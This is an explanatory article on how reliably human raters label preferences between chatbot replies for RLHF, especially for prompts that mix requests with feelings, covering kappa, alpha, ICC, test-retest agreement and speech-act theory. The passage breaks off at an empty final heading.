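# Rater reliability in preference labelling for prompts that combine several communicative intentions

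## Preference labels, mixed prompts and how agreement is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a chatbot on people's judgements of its replies. A rater reads a user's message (the prompt) and two replies to it, then records which reply is better. This record is a preference label. Developers collect many of these labels, fit a statistical model to them, and adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the model scores highly. Rater reliability is the extent to which the labels would be the same if another rater, or the same rater on another day, repeated the work.

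A communicative intention is what a speaker is trying to do with an utterance, such as make a request, pass on a fact, express a feeling or keep up social contact. A mixed prompt is a single message that carries two or more of these intentions. Mixed prompts are harder to label because the two replies may serve different parts of the message, in which case the rater has to decide which part matters most before saying which reply is better.

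In an invented example, a user writes: "My dad's in hospital and I can't think straight. Write my manager two sentences saying I'm off until Thursday. Sorry for dumping this on you." Reply A is only the two-sentence email. Reply B is three sentences of sympathy and a five-sentence email.

The middle sentence is a command with a length limit. The father's illness is context, "I can't think straight" expresses a feeling, and the apology at the end is a social gesture that people usually answer with some reassurance. Reply A follows the command exactly but doesn't address the distress. Reply B responds to the distress but exceeds the limit by three sentences. Raters who have read the prompt correctly will choose A if they put the instruction first and B if they put the person first.

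### From a comparison to a trained chatbot

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline in three stages. Raters compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each reply a score. The developers then fine-tune the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. This last stage uses the reward model's scores instead of the raters' judgements, so the raters' choices affect the chatbot only through what the reward model learned from them.

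Developers ask raters to compare replies because people find comparing easier than scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a rater who may not know whether a reply deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but is confident about which of two replies is more accurate or more concise. Some evidence comes from a related task, aesthetic judgement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the rankings of annotators who compared pairs correlated with the group's consensus at between 0.777 and 0.923, modestly higher than the 0.714 to 0.870 for annotators who scored items one at a time.

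Raters often use a graded scale. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes a five-point version that runs from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B, and an eight-point version from early RLHF work that has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Training usually discards the grades and keeps only which reply was "chosen" and which "rejected". Lambert also warns that the chosen reply is only better than the one beside it, and that both may be right or both wrong. For the hospital message, a reply with one kind line and a two-sentence email might have been better than both A and B, but a label comparing A and B cannot record that.

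The reward model gets from choices to scores through a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two replies, and P(A over B) is the probability that a rater picks A. This probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when A leads by one point, 0.88 when it leads by two and 0.95 when it leads by three. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that only the gap between the scores matters. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

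Training uses the formula to infer scores from labels. For each labelled pair, the developers compute a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen reply one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. The training procedure adjusts the model's scores to reduce the total penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as logistic regression, the ordinary statistical method for predicting a two-way outcome from a number, applied to reward differences.

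The formula assigns one number to the whole reply, so rA combines Reply A's compliance with the length limit, its brevity and its lack of any mention of the father. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things that a reward model combines into that single score, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the training objective uses the label without any record of which quality decided it, so the model has to infer the reasons statistically from many similar samples. If one rater chooses Reply A because it has two sentences, and another because sympathy from a machine seems insincere, the reward model receives the same label from both.

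A single score per reply also forces all replies into one ranking. As *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains, n items have n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities, and the model has only n−1 free parameters to reproduce them. For ten replies, that is 9 parameters for 45 probabilities. If a pool of raters prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits. A pool can produce such a cycle even when each rater's own preferences are consistent, provided the raters rank the replies differently (the paradox of majority voting).

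### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of reliability is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Most earlier work on preference data reported only this measure. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) collects some of the figures: 73 to 77% for comparisons of text summaries, 63% for an early set of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and 60% for music.

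Two raters who tossed coins would agree on half the pairs, so 63% is less impressive than it looks. The floor also moves with the number of options, from about 50% with two labels to 33% with three, and for this reason Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise against reporting raw percentages. The usual remedy for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

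The term po is the proportion of agreement the raters reached, and pe is the proportion they would reach by chance if each kept using the labels at the same rates but without regard to the item. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at the chance level and negative below it.

Suppose two raters label 100 pairs. Both choose A on 45 pairs and both choose B on 25. On 15 pairs the first rater chooses A and the second B, and on the other 15 the reverse. They agree on 70 pairs, so the observed agreement, po, is 0.70. Each rater chose A 60 times. Two raters choosing at random at that rate would both choose A in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases and both choose B in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the agreement expected by chance, pe, is 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375, which means the raters achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement over chance. A widely used scheme from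 1977 labels values between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair", but it was proposed without evidence for its boundaries, and the kappa value is more useful than the label.

Now suppose that both raters choose A on 81 pairs, both choose B on one, and they disagree on the other 18, with each rater choosing A on nine of those. Agreement rises to 82%. But each rater chose A on 90 of the 100 pairs, so chance alone would give agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.

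Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It appears whenever one category dominates, and in the scenarios in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it begins once the common category makes up more than about 60% of the items. It occurs readily in real data. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, two annotators checked test material for 200 pairs of situations. Kraus and Kroll compared two automatic classifiers that flag controversial questions, using 7,795 questions. Neither study concerns preference labels, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

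| What the two raters judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *PairPref*: does the remembered preference apply here? | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| *PairPref*: do the two situations form a controlled pair? | 99.50% | 0.000 |
| *PairPref*: is the request natural and answerable? | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| *PairPref*: is this candidate reply acceptable? | 87.72% | 0.728 |
| Kraus and Kroll: is this question controversial? | 87.0% | 0.094 |

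On the question about controlled pairs, one annotator accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. The chance-corrected agreement score of zero reflects how little there was to disagree about. On whether requests were answerable, one annotator rejected three of 400 situations and the other rejected six, with no overlap. *PairPref* rightly concludes that agreement on the dominant category does not establish agreement on the exceptions.

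The last two rows of the table have nearly the same raw agreement but very different kappas, because chance agreement was about 55% for the candidate replies and about 86% for the classifiers. The classifiers' low kappa reflects real disagreement, since one flagged 988 questions that the other let through, and both flagged only 64. A low kappa beside a high percentage can therefore mean either that exceptions were too rare to judge or that the raters truly differ about them, and checking the counts is the way to tell which. The same caution applies to reward-model data. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), AI judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether an answer stuck to its sources, but kappa was lower there than for the other criteria because 86% of the answers were rated "fully supported".

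With preference labels, kappa also depends on what A and B stand for. In the example of two raters with 82% agreement and a kappa of 0, A might always be the shorter reply. The same judgements could instead be coded as "left" or "right", with the shorter reply on the left in a random half of the pairs and both raters seeing the same arrangement. The raters would still agree on 82% of the pairs, but each would choose "left" about half the time, so chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.64. Both values are correct. Kappa is 0.64 under the second coding because the raters mostly pick the same reply. It is 0 under the first because, after accounting for their shared preference for short replies, they show no agreement about when to choose the longer one. For mixed prompts, these choices are often the interesting cases, where a longer and warmer reply was better.

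### Graded labels and larger panels

Cohen's kappa treats every mismatch as equally bad, which seems harsh when one rater finds A much better and another finds it slightly better. Weighted kappa gives each mismatch a penalty that grows with the distance between the two labels. It equals one minus the ratio of the observed penalties to those expected by chance. On a five-point scale, the penalty for a one-step mismatch is a quarter of the maximum under linear weights and a sixteenth under quadratic weights. Quadratic weights tend to give higher values, as *Automatic evaluation of degree of cleanliness in capsule endoscopy* notes in explaining its choice of linear weights, so two weighted kappas are comparable only if they use the same weights.

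Partial credit can make preference data look more reliable than it is. "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" are two steps apart on the five-point scale, so quadratic weights give this disagreement a quarter of the full penalty. Once the developers reduce the labels to chosen and rejected, however, the two raters' answers are opposites. Weighted kappa can therefore be respectable even when the training labels contradict each other on many pairs.

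Cohen's kappa, weighted or not, handles two raters. For larger panels, Kraus and Kroll recommend Fleiss' kappa if every rater labels every item, and Krippendorff's alpha if some ratings are missing, as is normal in paid annotation. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works for any number of raters, and the analyst can define disagreement as a plain mismatch for unordered categories or as a distance for ranks and scores. When Kraus and Kroll asked 80 people whether questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, each person saw only ten of the 50 questions, and alpha was 0.21. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured agreement on judgements of similarity rather than preference. It used the version of alpha for ordered scales, also because no annotator saw everything, and obtained 0.606 for how alike two replies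 were in form but only 0.329 for how alike they were in meaning.

Measured agreement can depend more on how the analyst codes the labels than on the raters. Broukhim and colleagues collected scores and choices for the same text replies. Alpha was 0.228 for the scores and 0.217 for the choices coded as an ordered scale, but 0.031 for the choices coded as unordered categories. They attribute the last figure to their design. They varied which reply came first, so two raters who preferred the same reply could record opposite letters.

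### Intraclass correlation and the average of several raters

When raters give scores, agreement is usually measured with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. The total also includes differences between raters and random error. An ICC of 0.25 means that a quarter of the variance comes from differences between the replies.

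The ICC has two common versions. The absolute-agreement version is lower when one rater is consistently stricter than another, while the consistency version is unaffected. If one rater scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.77. A consistency value above the absolute-agreement value is a sign of systematic bias between raters, so Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both. Differences in strictness can be large. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65.

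A rater's generosity does not affect which of two replies they prefer, because a generous rater adds the same amount to both scores. The main concern on mixed prompts is a difference in weighting. If one rater gives most credit for following the instruction and another for acknowledging the distress, they rank the two replies differently.

The best ICC figures for preferences between chatbot replies come from Broukhim and colleagues. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked to 21 chatbots and scored the replies themselves, and asked new raters to score two replies to each on a slider from 1 to 100. For text, the ICC was 0.241 for a single rater (95% interval 0.170 to 0.299) and 0.738 for the average over about nine raters. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* classes values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate,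 0.75 to 0.9 as good and anything higher as excellent. On that scale, the reliability of a single rater was poor and that of the average was moderate, just short of good. The researchers had screened out emotionally distressing content, so the sample may well have contained nothing like the message about the hospital.

Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel. If each rater's error has variance E and the true differences between replies have variance T, one rater's reliability is r = T / (T + E). The average of k raters has error variance E/k, so its reliability is T / (T + E/k), and some algebra turns this into

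reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.27 and three raters, the result is 0.81 / 1.54, or about 0.53. Reaching 0.75 from the same r takes nine raters. The formula also reproduces the measurements of Broukhim and colleagues, giving 0.74 for a single-rater value of 0.241 and an average panel of 8.9 raters. A published ICC may describe one rater or the mean of a panel, so readers should check which. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, in which three evaluators rated answers to dental patients, follows good practice by reporting both.

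The formula treats all differences between raters as random error. Averaging removes the effects of slips, moods and lapses of attention, but it does not resolve differences in standards. If some raters in the pool give priority to the command in a prompt and others to the feeling, a larger panel measures the proportions more exactly but does not bring the two groups into agreement. The average becomes reproducible because a second large panel from the same pool would contain the same mixture. A panel from another pool, say nurses instead of office managers, might have a different mixture and an equally reproducible average that favours the other response.

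Raters can disagree because an item is ambiguous or their values differ, as well as because someone made a mistake. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) observes that the standard practice is still to fit one reward model to the pooled judgements.

### Test-retest agreement

Researchers show the same rater the same item twice to separate a rater's slips from differences between raters. Test-retest agreement is the share of repeated judgements that match the first. Swapping the order of the two replies the second time, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* did, helps because a rater who habitually picks the left-hand reply would otherwise appear consistent.

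*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a rare measurement of rater consistency on actual preference labels. Participants compared pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one reply "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better. With so few comparisons, each percentage could be off by ten points or more.

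That 68% is what we would see if a rater had a firm preference on every pair but recorded the wrong one a fifth of the time, at random. Labels from two sessions would match when both were right or both were wrong, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of cases. Two different raters with identical standards and the same error rate would also agree on only 68% of pairs. The 63% agreement for early helpfulness and harmlessness labels is not far below this. The comparison is loose because the data and the people differ, but the calculation shows that raters can disagree on about a third of pairs even when they value the same things.

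Raters are also inconsistent when they score single replies. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored. In 136 of 683 pairs, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same polite answer to the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This person seems to have had no opinion about the answer, which is reasonable for a reply to "Hello". A second case is more relevant to mixed prompts. A rater scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer can be read as balanced or evasive, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the score depended on which reading came to mind. A rater could similarly see Reply A as efficient one day and cold another.

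### Reliability and validity

All these statistics measure whether labels repeat. They do not measure validity, which is whether a label reflects what the user needed. Noise in the labels weakens their correlation with anything else, so reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, a measurement's correlation with any outside standard cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A single rater with a reliability of 0.241 could therefore correlate with the user's need at 0.49 at most, and an average with a reliability of 0.738 at 0.86. High agreement does not guarantee that labels come near these limits.

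Kraus and Kroll retell a cautionary tale about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard on definitions that would make their coders agree, and the coders became reliable. But the resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, and few viewers would have recognised that definition of violence.

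The word "better" creates the same risk in preference labelling, as does "helpful", which many instructions use instead. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A rater who always reads it as "informative" will easily pass a retest while measuring something other than what the developers intended. Consistency checks cannot detect this. A panel that reads "better" as "shorter" would choose Reply A every time and show excellent agreement, and a panel that rewards visible effort would choose Reply B just as unanimously.

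Only the user who wrote a prompt knows which reply was useful, and that person is seldom the rater. PRISM is an exception because the people who held the conversations also scored the replies. When Broukhim and colleagues compared those scores with the ones outsiders gave to the same text replies, the averages differed by less than half a point out of 100. This is some evidence that outsiders are about as generous as users overall, but it doesn't show whether they favoured the same reply on any given prompt, since differences in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

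## How several intentions in one prompt divide raters

Before comparing the two replies to the hospital message, a rater has to interpret what the writer was doing. The writer might have been asking for an email, confiding in someone, or both. Raters who interpret the message differently can prefer different replies even if they agree entirely about what makes a reply good.

### Classes of speech act

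Philosophers call the things people do by speaking "speech acts". J. L. Austin founded the theory, and John Searle sorted speech acts into five classes in 1975. The table lists these classes, following the summary in *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026), alongside the parts of the hospital message that fit them.

| Class | What the speaker does | Examples | In the hospital message |
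|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | States something true or false | Reports, claims | "My dad's in hospital" |
| Directive | Tries to get the listener to act | Commands, requests | "Write my manager two sentences" |
| Expressive | Shows a feeling or attitude | Apologies, congratulations | "Sorry for dumping this on you" |
| Commissive | Takes on a future action | Promises, offers, threats | None |
| Declaration | Changes a state of affairs by authority | Nominations, declarations of war | None |

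"I can't think straight" is harder to classify. It has the grammar of an assertive, but most readers would take it as an expression of distress, and some as a hint that the chatbot should do the thinking. Searle separates the propositional content of an utterance (what it is about) from its illocutionary force (what the speaker does with it). Speakers often leave the force unstated. "The music is too loud" can be a request to turn the volume down, although the sentence only describes the music.

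Listeners infer the intended meaning from context, and they do not always infer the same one. Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, kept the wording of 300 everyday questions fixed and varied the situation. "Have you done your homework?" is a plain question by default, but it means "stop playing" when a stern father says it to a daughter who is gaming, and it is an admission of not having finished when a panicked student says it to classmates. Annotators read each question with its situation and picked the implied meaning from five candidates. At least four out of five annotators agreed on 80.8% of the items.

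The other fifth failed that test even though GPT-4o wrote each situation to convey a single meaning. Unclear writing may have caused some of those failures. The annotators' consensus matched the intended meaning in almost 90% of cases for insults and rhetorical remarks, and less often for indirect requests and offers. They were interpreting situations, not comparing replies, but a rater who sees only the hospital message has less information than these annotators had.

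### Several functions in one utterance

Researchers who annotate conversations found long ago that one label per utterance is not enough. The 2012 international standard for this work, ISO 24617-2, lets annotators assign several functions to a single stretch of speech. Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues (2017), in *Dialogue Act Annotation with the ISO 24617-2 Standard*, illustrate this with a meeting in which Anne asks Henry to take the group through some slides. Her question both makes a request and gives Henry the turn to speak. By answering "Ehm... sure, just ordering my notes," Henry takes the turn, stalls for time, accepts the request and explains the delay.

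Annotators label functional segments, the shortest stretches that carry a communicative function. Segments may overlap and may be shorter than a sentence. Each function belongs to one of nine dimensions of communication. The task dimension covers whatever the conversation is for. Two dimensions cover feedback on whether the speaker or the listener has understood, and two cover corrections to one's own speech or someone else's. The other four cover turn-taking, timing, the structure of the conversation, and social obligations such as greeting, thanking and apologising.

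Even scripted sentences can need two labels. In *Mapping the Dialog Act Annotations of the LEGO Corpus*, Ribeiro, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos (2016) applied the standard to a telephone system for bus times. The system's welcome message both opens the conversation and greets the caller. When the system repeats a destination and asks "Is this correct?", it reports what it has understood and asks the caller to confirm it.

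An annotator using the standard could mark the hospital message as a statement, a request and an apology, and could link the father's illness to the request as its reason. A rater has to make the same judgement informally. A reply can pass over the illness if it only explains the absence, but doing so is a fault if the writer mentioned it to share bad news.

The standard has no separate dimension for distress. Its first edition let annotators attach a "sentiment" to an act, such as regret to an answer, but prescribed no set of sentiments. The second edition, which the *DIT++ Taxonomy of Dialogue Acts, Annotation Scheme, and DiAML* dates to December 2020, handles emotion through an optional add-on that records a category and an intensity from 0 to 1. In *The ISO Standard for Dialogue Act Annotation, Second Edition*, Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues (2020) considered a separate dimension for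 worry, reassurance and encouragement, which are common when doctors talk to patients, but left the matter undecided. Since specialists with a scheme built for mixed utterances had not settled where an expression of worry belongs, raters with no scheme are unlikely to all classify it the same way.

The agreement figures in the 2017 chapter support this. When three annotators marked which dimensions an utterance belonged to, kappa was 0.83 for the task dimension and at least 0.90 for every other dimension. They agreed less on the exact function. In the task dimension, kappa for the function was 0.47, or 0.71 with partial credit for closely related labels such as "answer" and "confirm".

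Sentiment produced the widest spread in agreement. Four untrained students labelled it in recordings of meetings, and kappa for the six pairs of students ran from 0.25 to 0.70. Most of that range comes from one student, whose three pairs scored 0.25, 0.30 and 0.36, while the other three pairs scored between 0.60 and 0.70. Part of the disagreement arose because some students wrote "neutral" wherever they saw no clear sentiment, while others labelled only the segments that had one. The annotators and recordings differed between these experiments, so the figures are only rough evidence that people find it easier to recognise that an utterance serves a social or practical purpose than to identify the feeling it expresses.

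Full annotation is also slow. In *Automatic Recognition of the General-Purpose Communicative Functions*, Ribeiro, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos (2020) knew of only one public collection that followed the standard completely, with 15 English and 9 Dutch dialogues. Studies of chatbot prompts cover thousands of messages and use much simpler labels.

### What one label per prompt leaves out

Šekrst and Karlić studied 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the prompts, GPT 5.5 made a second pass, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. Directives made up 97.7% of the 2023 prompts and 98.4% of the 2025 prompts. The rest were "phatic", meaning social talk such as greetings, thanks and goodbyes.

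Mixed prompts may look rare in these figures because of how the researchers coded them. They counted a prompt as phatic only if it requested nothing, so any message with a request in it became a directive, whatever else it contained. They also had no code for emotion. The hospital message would be coded as a directive with an imperative verb and a clearly named action, and the data would not record the father or the distress. One real prompt coded as a directive praises the chatbot's work, thanks it and then tells it not to move on to future topics.

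The study's closest measure of mixed prompts is the share of directives with politeness or other social markers, which was 16.2% in 2023 and 10.9% in 2025. This is a poor estimate, and the share of prompts that express a feeling within a request remains unknown from these data. The measure counts phrases like "could you", which may only be a way of wording the request, and misses a user who describes a bad week without saying please. People may also be less willing to publish a conversation about a sick parent than one about code.

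The study's largest finding is that, among prompts that set a task, the share that didn't name the requested action rose from 37.1% to 52.0%. For example, a user might paste an essay and write only "below is my essay", without saying whether the chatbot should edit it or comment on it. Some of the rise comes from follow-up messages such as "try again", which rely on earlier turns and were more common in the 2025 sample. In opening messages alone, the share rose from 32.4% to 44.6%.

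ChatGPT's users changed between the two years, so the rise need not mean that individuals changed their habits. The researchers also settled differences by discussion and computed no agreement statistic, so it is unclear how often two readers would have separated an implied action from a named one in the same way. The trend matters for rating because raters have to supply every action that a user leaves out. Two raters who supply different actions are judging the replies against different tasks.

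### Sorting prompts by their main intention

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, measured how consistently people name the main intention of a prompt. They used three classes:

- Information-seeking prompts ask for a fact or an explanation, sometimes indirectly, as in "I keep hearing about X and I do not get it".
- Direction-seeking prompts ask for guidance or next steps. "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" counts, because it implies a wish to fix the problem.
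- Expressive prompts convey a feeling or an attitude, as in "I feel so relieved today".

The researchers wrote 30 prompts, ten for each class, some of which mixed intentions, such as frustration and a plea for help. They recruited 60 people online and kept 51 after quality checks. Each person read short definitions of the classes and assigned every prompt to exactly one class.

Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for larger panels, was 0.414. Two participants chosen at random gave a prompt the same class 61.2% of the time. Together, these figures imply chance agreement of about 34%, as expected if participants used three classes about equally often.

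Agreement varied widely between prompts, which the average does not show. Hota and Jokinen also report modal agreement, the share of people who chose the most popular class for a prompt. It ranged from 0.431 to 1.000, with a median of 0.716. All 51 people agreed on at least one prompt, but only 22 chose the leading class on the most disputed one. Two random participants would have agreed on that prompt between 33% and 38% of the time, depending on how the other 29 people split between the remaining two classes. Guessing would give about the same rate.

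The same experiment gave the prompts to five language models, all now several generations old. GPT-4o chose the participants' most popular class for 26 of the 30 prompts (87%), and GPT-3.5 for only ten, again no better than guessing. On the median prompt, 72% of people chose the most popular class, so a model can predict the majority reading better than many individual readers do. Its agreement with the majority doesn't show whether the minority misread the prompt.

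Hota and Jokinen assigned intended classes to mixed prompts by asking what a cooperative reply should do first. A prompt was expressive if the reply should acknowledge the feeling before giving advice or facts, direction-seeking if it should start with steps or recommendations, and information-seeking if it should start by explaining. Additional rules covered borderline cases. For example, "Why does this always happen to me?" counted as expressive unless the user clearly wanted a technical explanation.

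The 51 participants received none of these rules. Each had to decide alone what to do with a prompt that fitted two classes, which probably lowered agreement. But the researchers had written the prompts to fit the classes, which probably raised it. Real users do not write with three classes in mind, so agreement on their messages could well be lower. The study does not report agreement separately for the mixed prompts, so it cannot show that they caused the disagreement.

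The rule also probably would not have settled a case like the hospital message. The message explicitly requests an action, so it is direction-seeking under the researchers' basic definitions. But a reader who believes that any decent reply would begin with a word about the father would call it expressive under the rule for mixed prompts. The rule replaces a vague question about the user's main intention with a more specific one about the reply, but readers can still answer that question differently.

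Forcing annotators to choose a single class causes problems, but so does letting them list every intention. *Understanding the User* (2024) describes a dataset of search queries with more than one possible purpose. It started with 26 queries and 69 intents, or between two and three per query. When annotators could add their own intents, the total rose to 171, more than six per query. The researchers then merged the additions by hand, which left 24 queries and 69 intents. They note that standard agreement measures are hard to compute on such data because people describe purposes at different levels of detail. One annotator might write "wants help with work" where another writes "wants an email" and "wants to sound professional". The dataset covers search queries rather than chatbot messages, but a long personal message gives readers even more to list.

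### Raters who read and score alike

Suppose now that every rater reads the hospital message the same way and judges both replies identically. They all rate Reply A, the bare email, 3 points higher than the other reply on following the instruction and 4 points lower on warmth. They can still choose different replies if they give different weights to following the instruction and warmth.

Let w be the weight that a rater gives to the instruction, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − w for warmth. The overall lead of Reply A is then

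lead of A = 3w − 4(1 − w) = 7w − 4

This is positive only if w exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. A rater with a weight of 0.6 chooses A, and one with a weight of 0.5 chooses B. In general, if A leads by a points on one component and trails by b on the other, the rater chooses A only if the weight on the first component exceeds b/(a + b).

If the raters' weights are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.9, about 55% of the raters choose A, because 0.329 of the range's total width of 0.6 lies above 0.571. Two raters picked at random both choose A in 0.55 × 0.55 of cases and both choose B in 0.45 × 0.45, so they agree about half the time. That is as often as if they had tossed coins, even though nobody has made a mistake and everyone would give the same scores for the two components. If all the weights instead lie between 0.8 and 1.0, every rater chooses A.

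Real raters also make mistakes, especially when they find the replies nearly equal. The Bradley-Terry formula can represent this if the rater's own lead for A replaces the difference in reward scores. A rater with a weight of 0.6 has a lead of 0.2 and picks A 55% of the time, while one with a weight of 0.9 has a lead of 2.3 and picks it 91% of the time. Averaging over all the weights in each range gives the lower half of this table.

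| Weight on the instruction | Choices for A | Two raters agree | One rater agrees with own earlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.9, no slips | 55% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.8 to 1.0, no slips | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 to 0.9, with slips | 54% | 50% | 63% |
| 0.8 to 1.0, with slips | 90% | 83% | 83% |

The last two columns suggest a test for the problem. Raters agree with themselves more often than with one another when the weights differ widely, but the two figures are nearly equal when the weights are close, and slips then account for almost all the disagreement. The test requires both figures from the same raters on the same pairs.

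The arithmetic assumes that raters add up weighted scores, but some may follow a stricter rule. A rater who rejects any reply that breaks an explicit limit behaves in those cases as if w were 1, and one who rejects any cold reply to a distressed person behaves as if w were 0. Raters in a pool split evenly between the two rules would also agree half the time, though each would repeat their own choices very reliably.

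Some evidence suggests that people differ in how they weigh a fitting response against an understanding of their feelings. *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of empathy in conversations with chatbots, asked users what they valued. They ranked the two about equally overall, but more of them favoured the fitting response. One explained that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful". Others complained about unsolicited advice. Another participant at first thought of empathy as phrases like "I am so sorry". After one conversation with the chatbot and some reading about types of empathy, they wanted something subtler, with the content and format of the answer adapted to the emotion. This suggests that how a person weighs these things can change quite easily. These users were describing their own conversations, not labelling pairs of replies.

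Hota and Jokinen's second experiment shows how differences in the weight raters give to each intention could go undetected in ordinary ratings. In it, 84 people rated single replies to the same 30 prompts for relevance and quality on a five-point scale. The statistical model for relevance accounted for which chatbot wrote the reply, the class of the prompt and whether the chatbot had received a description of the user's intention. The remaining variance comprised 0.225 from differences in participants' overall generosity, 0.091 from lasting differences between replies and 0.538 from everything else. That last component includes both slips and any tendency for one person to value a particular reply more than another person does, and the experiment had no repeat ratings that could separate the two.

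### Raters who read the prompt differently

Differences in reading can produce the same labels as differences in weight. Let z stand for a reading of the prompt, p(z) for the share of raters who adopt it, and P(A given z) for the probability that a rater with that reading chooses A. The overall share of choices for A is

P(A) = sum over all readings z of p(z) × P(A given z)

Suppose half the raters think the writer of the hospital message wants only an email, and 90% of them choose A. The other half think the writer also wants comfort, and 20% of them choose A. Then P(A) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and two random raters agree about half the time. Two raters who read the message the same way agree much more often, 82% of the time if they think the writer wants only an email and 68% if they think the writer also wants comfort.

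The pool with identical readings and weights from 0.3 to 0.9 also gave 55% for A and 50% agreement, so one label from each rater is not enough to tell the two situations apart. Asking each rater to label the pair again would not always help, because raters can also change their reading. In this example, raters who keep their reading match their own earlier label 75% of the time. If they form a new reading each time, they match it only 50% of the time, the same as two different raters, and a real ambiguity in the prompt looks like carelessness by the raters.

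Hota and Jokinen's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the readings might matter. Suppose that 71.6% of raters, the median share for the leading class, see a request for an email and the rest see a need for comfort. With the same invented choice probabilities, P(A) is 0.70 and two raters agree 58% of the time, compared with 82% if all raters had seen only a request for an email. Raters can therefore show what seems like respectable agreement on intentions and still lose most of their agreement on preferences above the 50% expected from random choices, if the two readings favour different replies.

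If the user added a sentence such as "just the email, please", most raters would read the prompt the same way, but they might still give different weight to what the user wanted. For example, two raters may both know that the user wanted an email and would have welcomed some comfort, but disagree about how serious it is to write five sentences when the user asked for two.

### When mixing does no harm

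Neither cause divides raters if one reply is at least as good as the other on every component and better on one that every rater values. Suppose Reply C opens with one kind line and then gives the two-sentence email, matches A on the instruction because the limit applied only to the email, and is 3 points warmer. Its lead over A is 3(1 − w), which is positive for any rater who gives warmth any weight. Everyone in the pool with weights from 0.3 to 0.9 therefore prefers C to A.

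Reply B is still 1 point warmer than C but 3 points worse on the instruction. C leads B by 3w − (1 − w), or 4w − 1, which is positive whenever w exceeds 0.25, so everyone in the pool again chooses C. The raters who split almost evenly between A and B are unanimous on both of these pairs, even though the prompt and their weights are the same. Agreement therefore depends on the pair of replies as much as on the prompt.

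This agreement depends on the raters sharing a view of the components. If they feel the kind line goes slightly against the instruction and take one point off C for it, C beats A only for weights below 0.75. A quarter of the pool then prefers A, and agreement on that pair falls from 100% to about 63%.

If at least 80% of raters would choose a reply under every plausible reading of a prompt, at least 80% choose it overall, whatever share of raters adopts each reading. A dataset full of mixed prompts can therefore show high agreement if most of its pairs set a good reply against a poor one. Agreement would be lower for the same prompts if the developers compared two strong replies that served different parts of the message, and these are the pairs from which a reward model could learn to balance the parts.

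### The missing experiment

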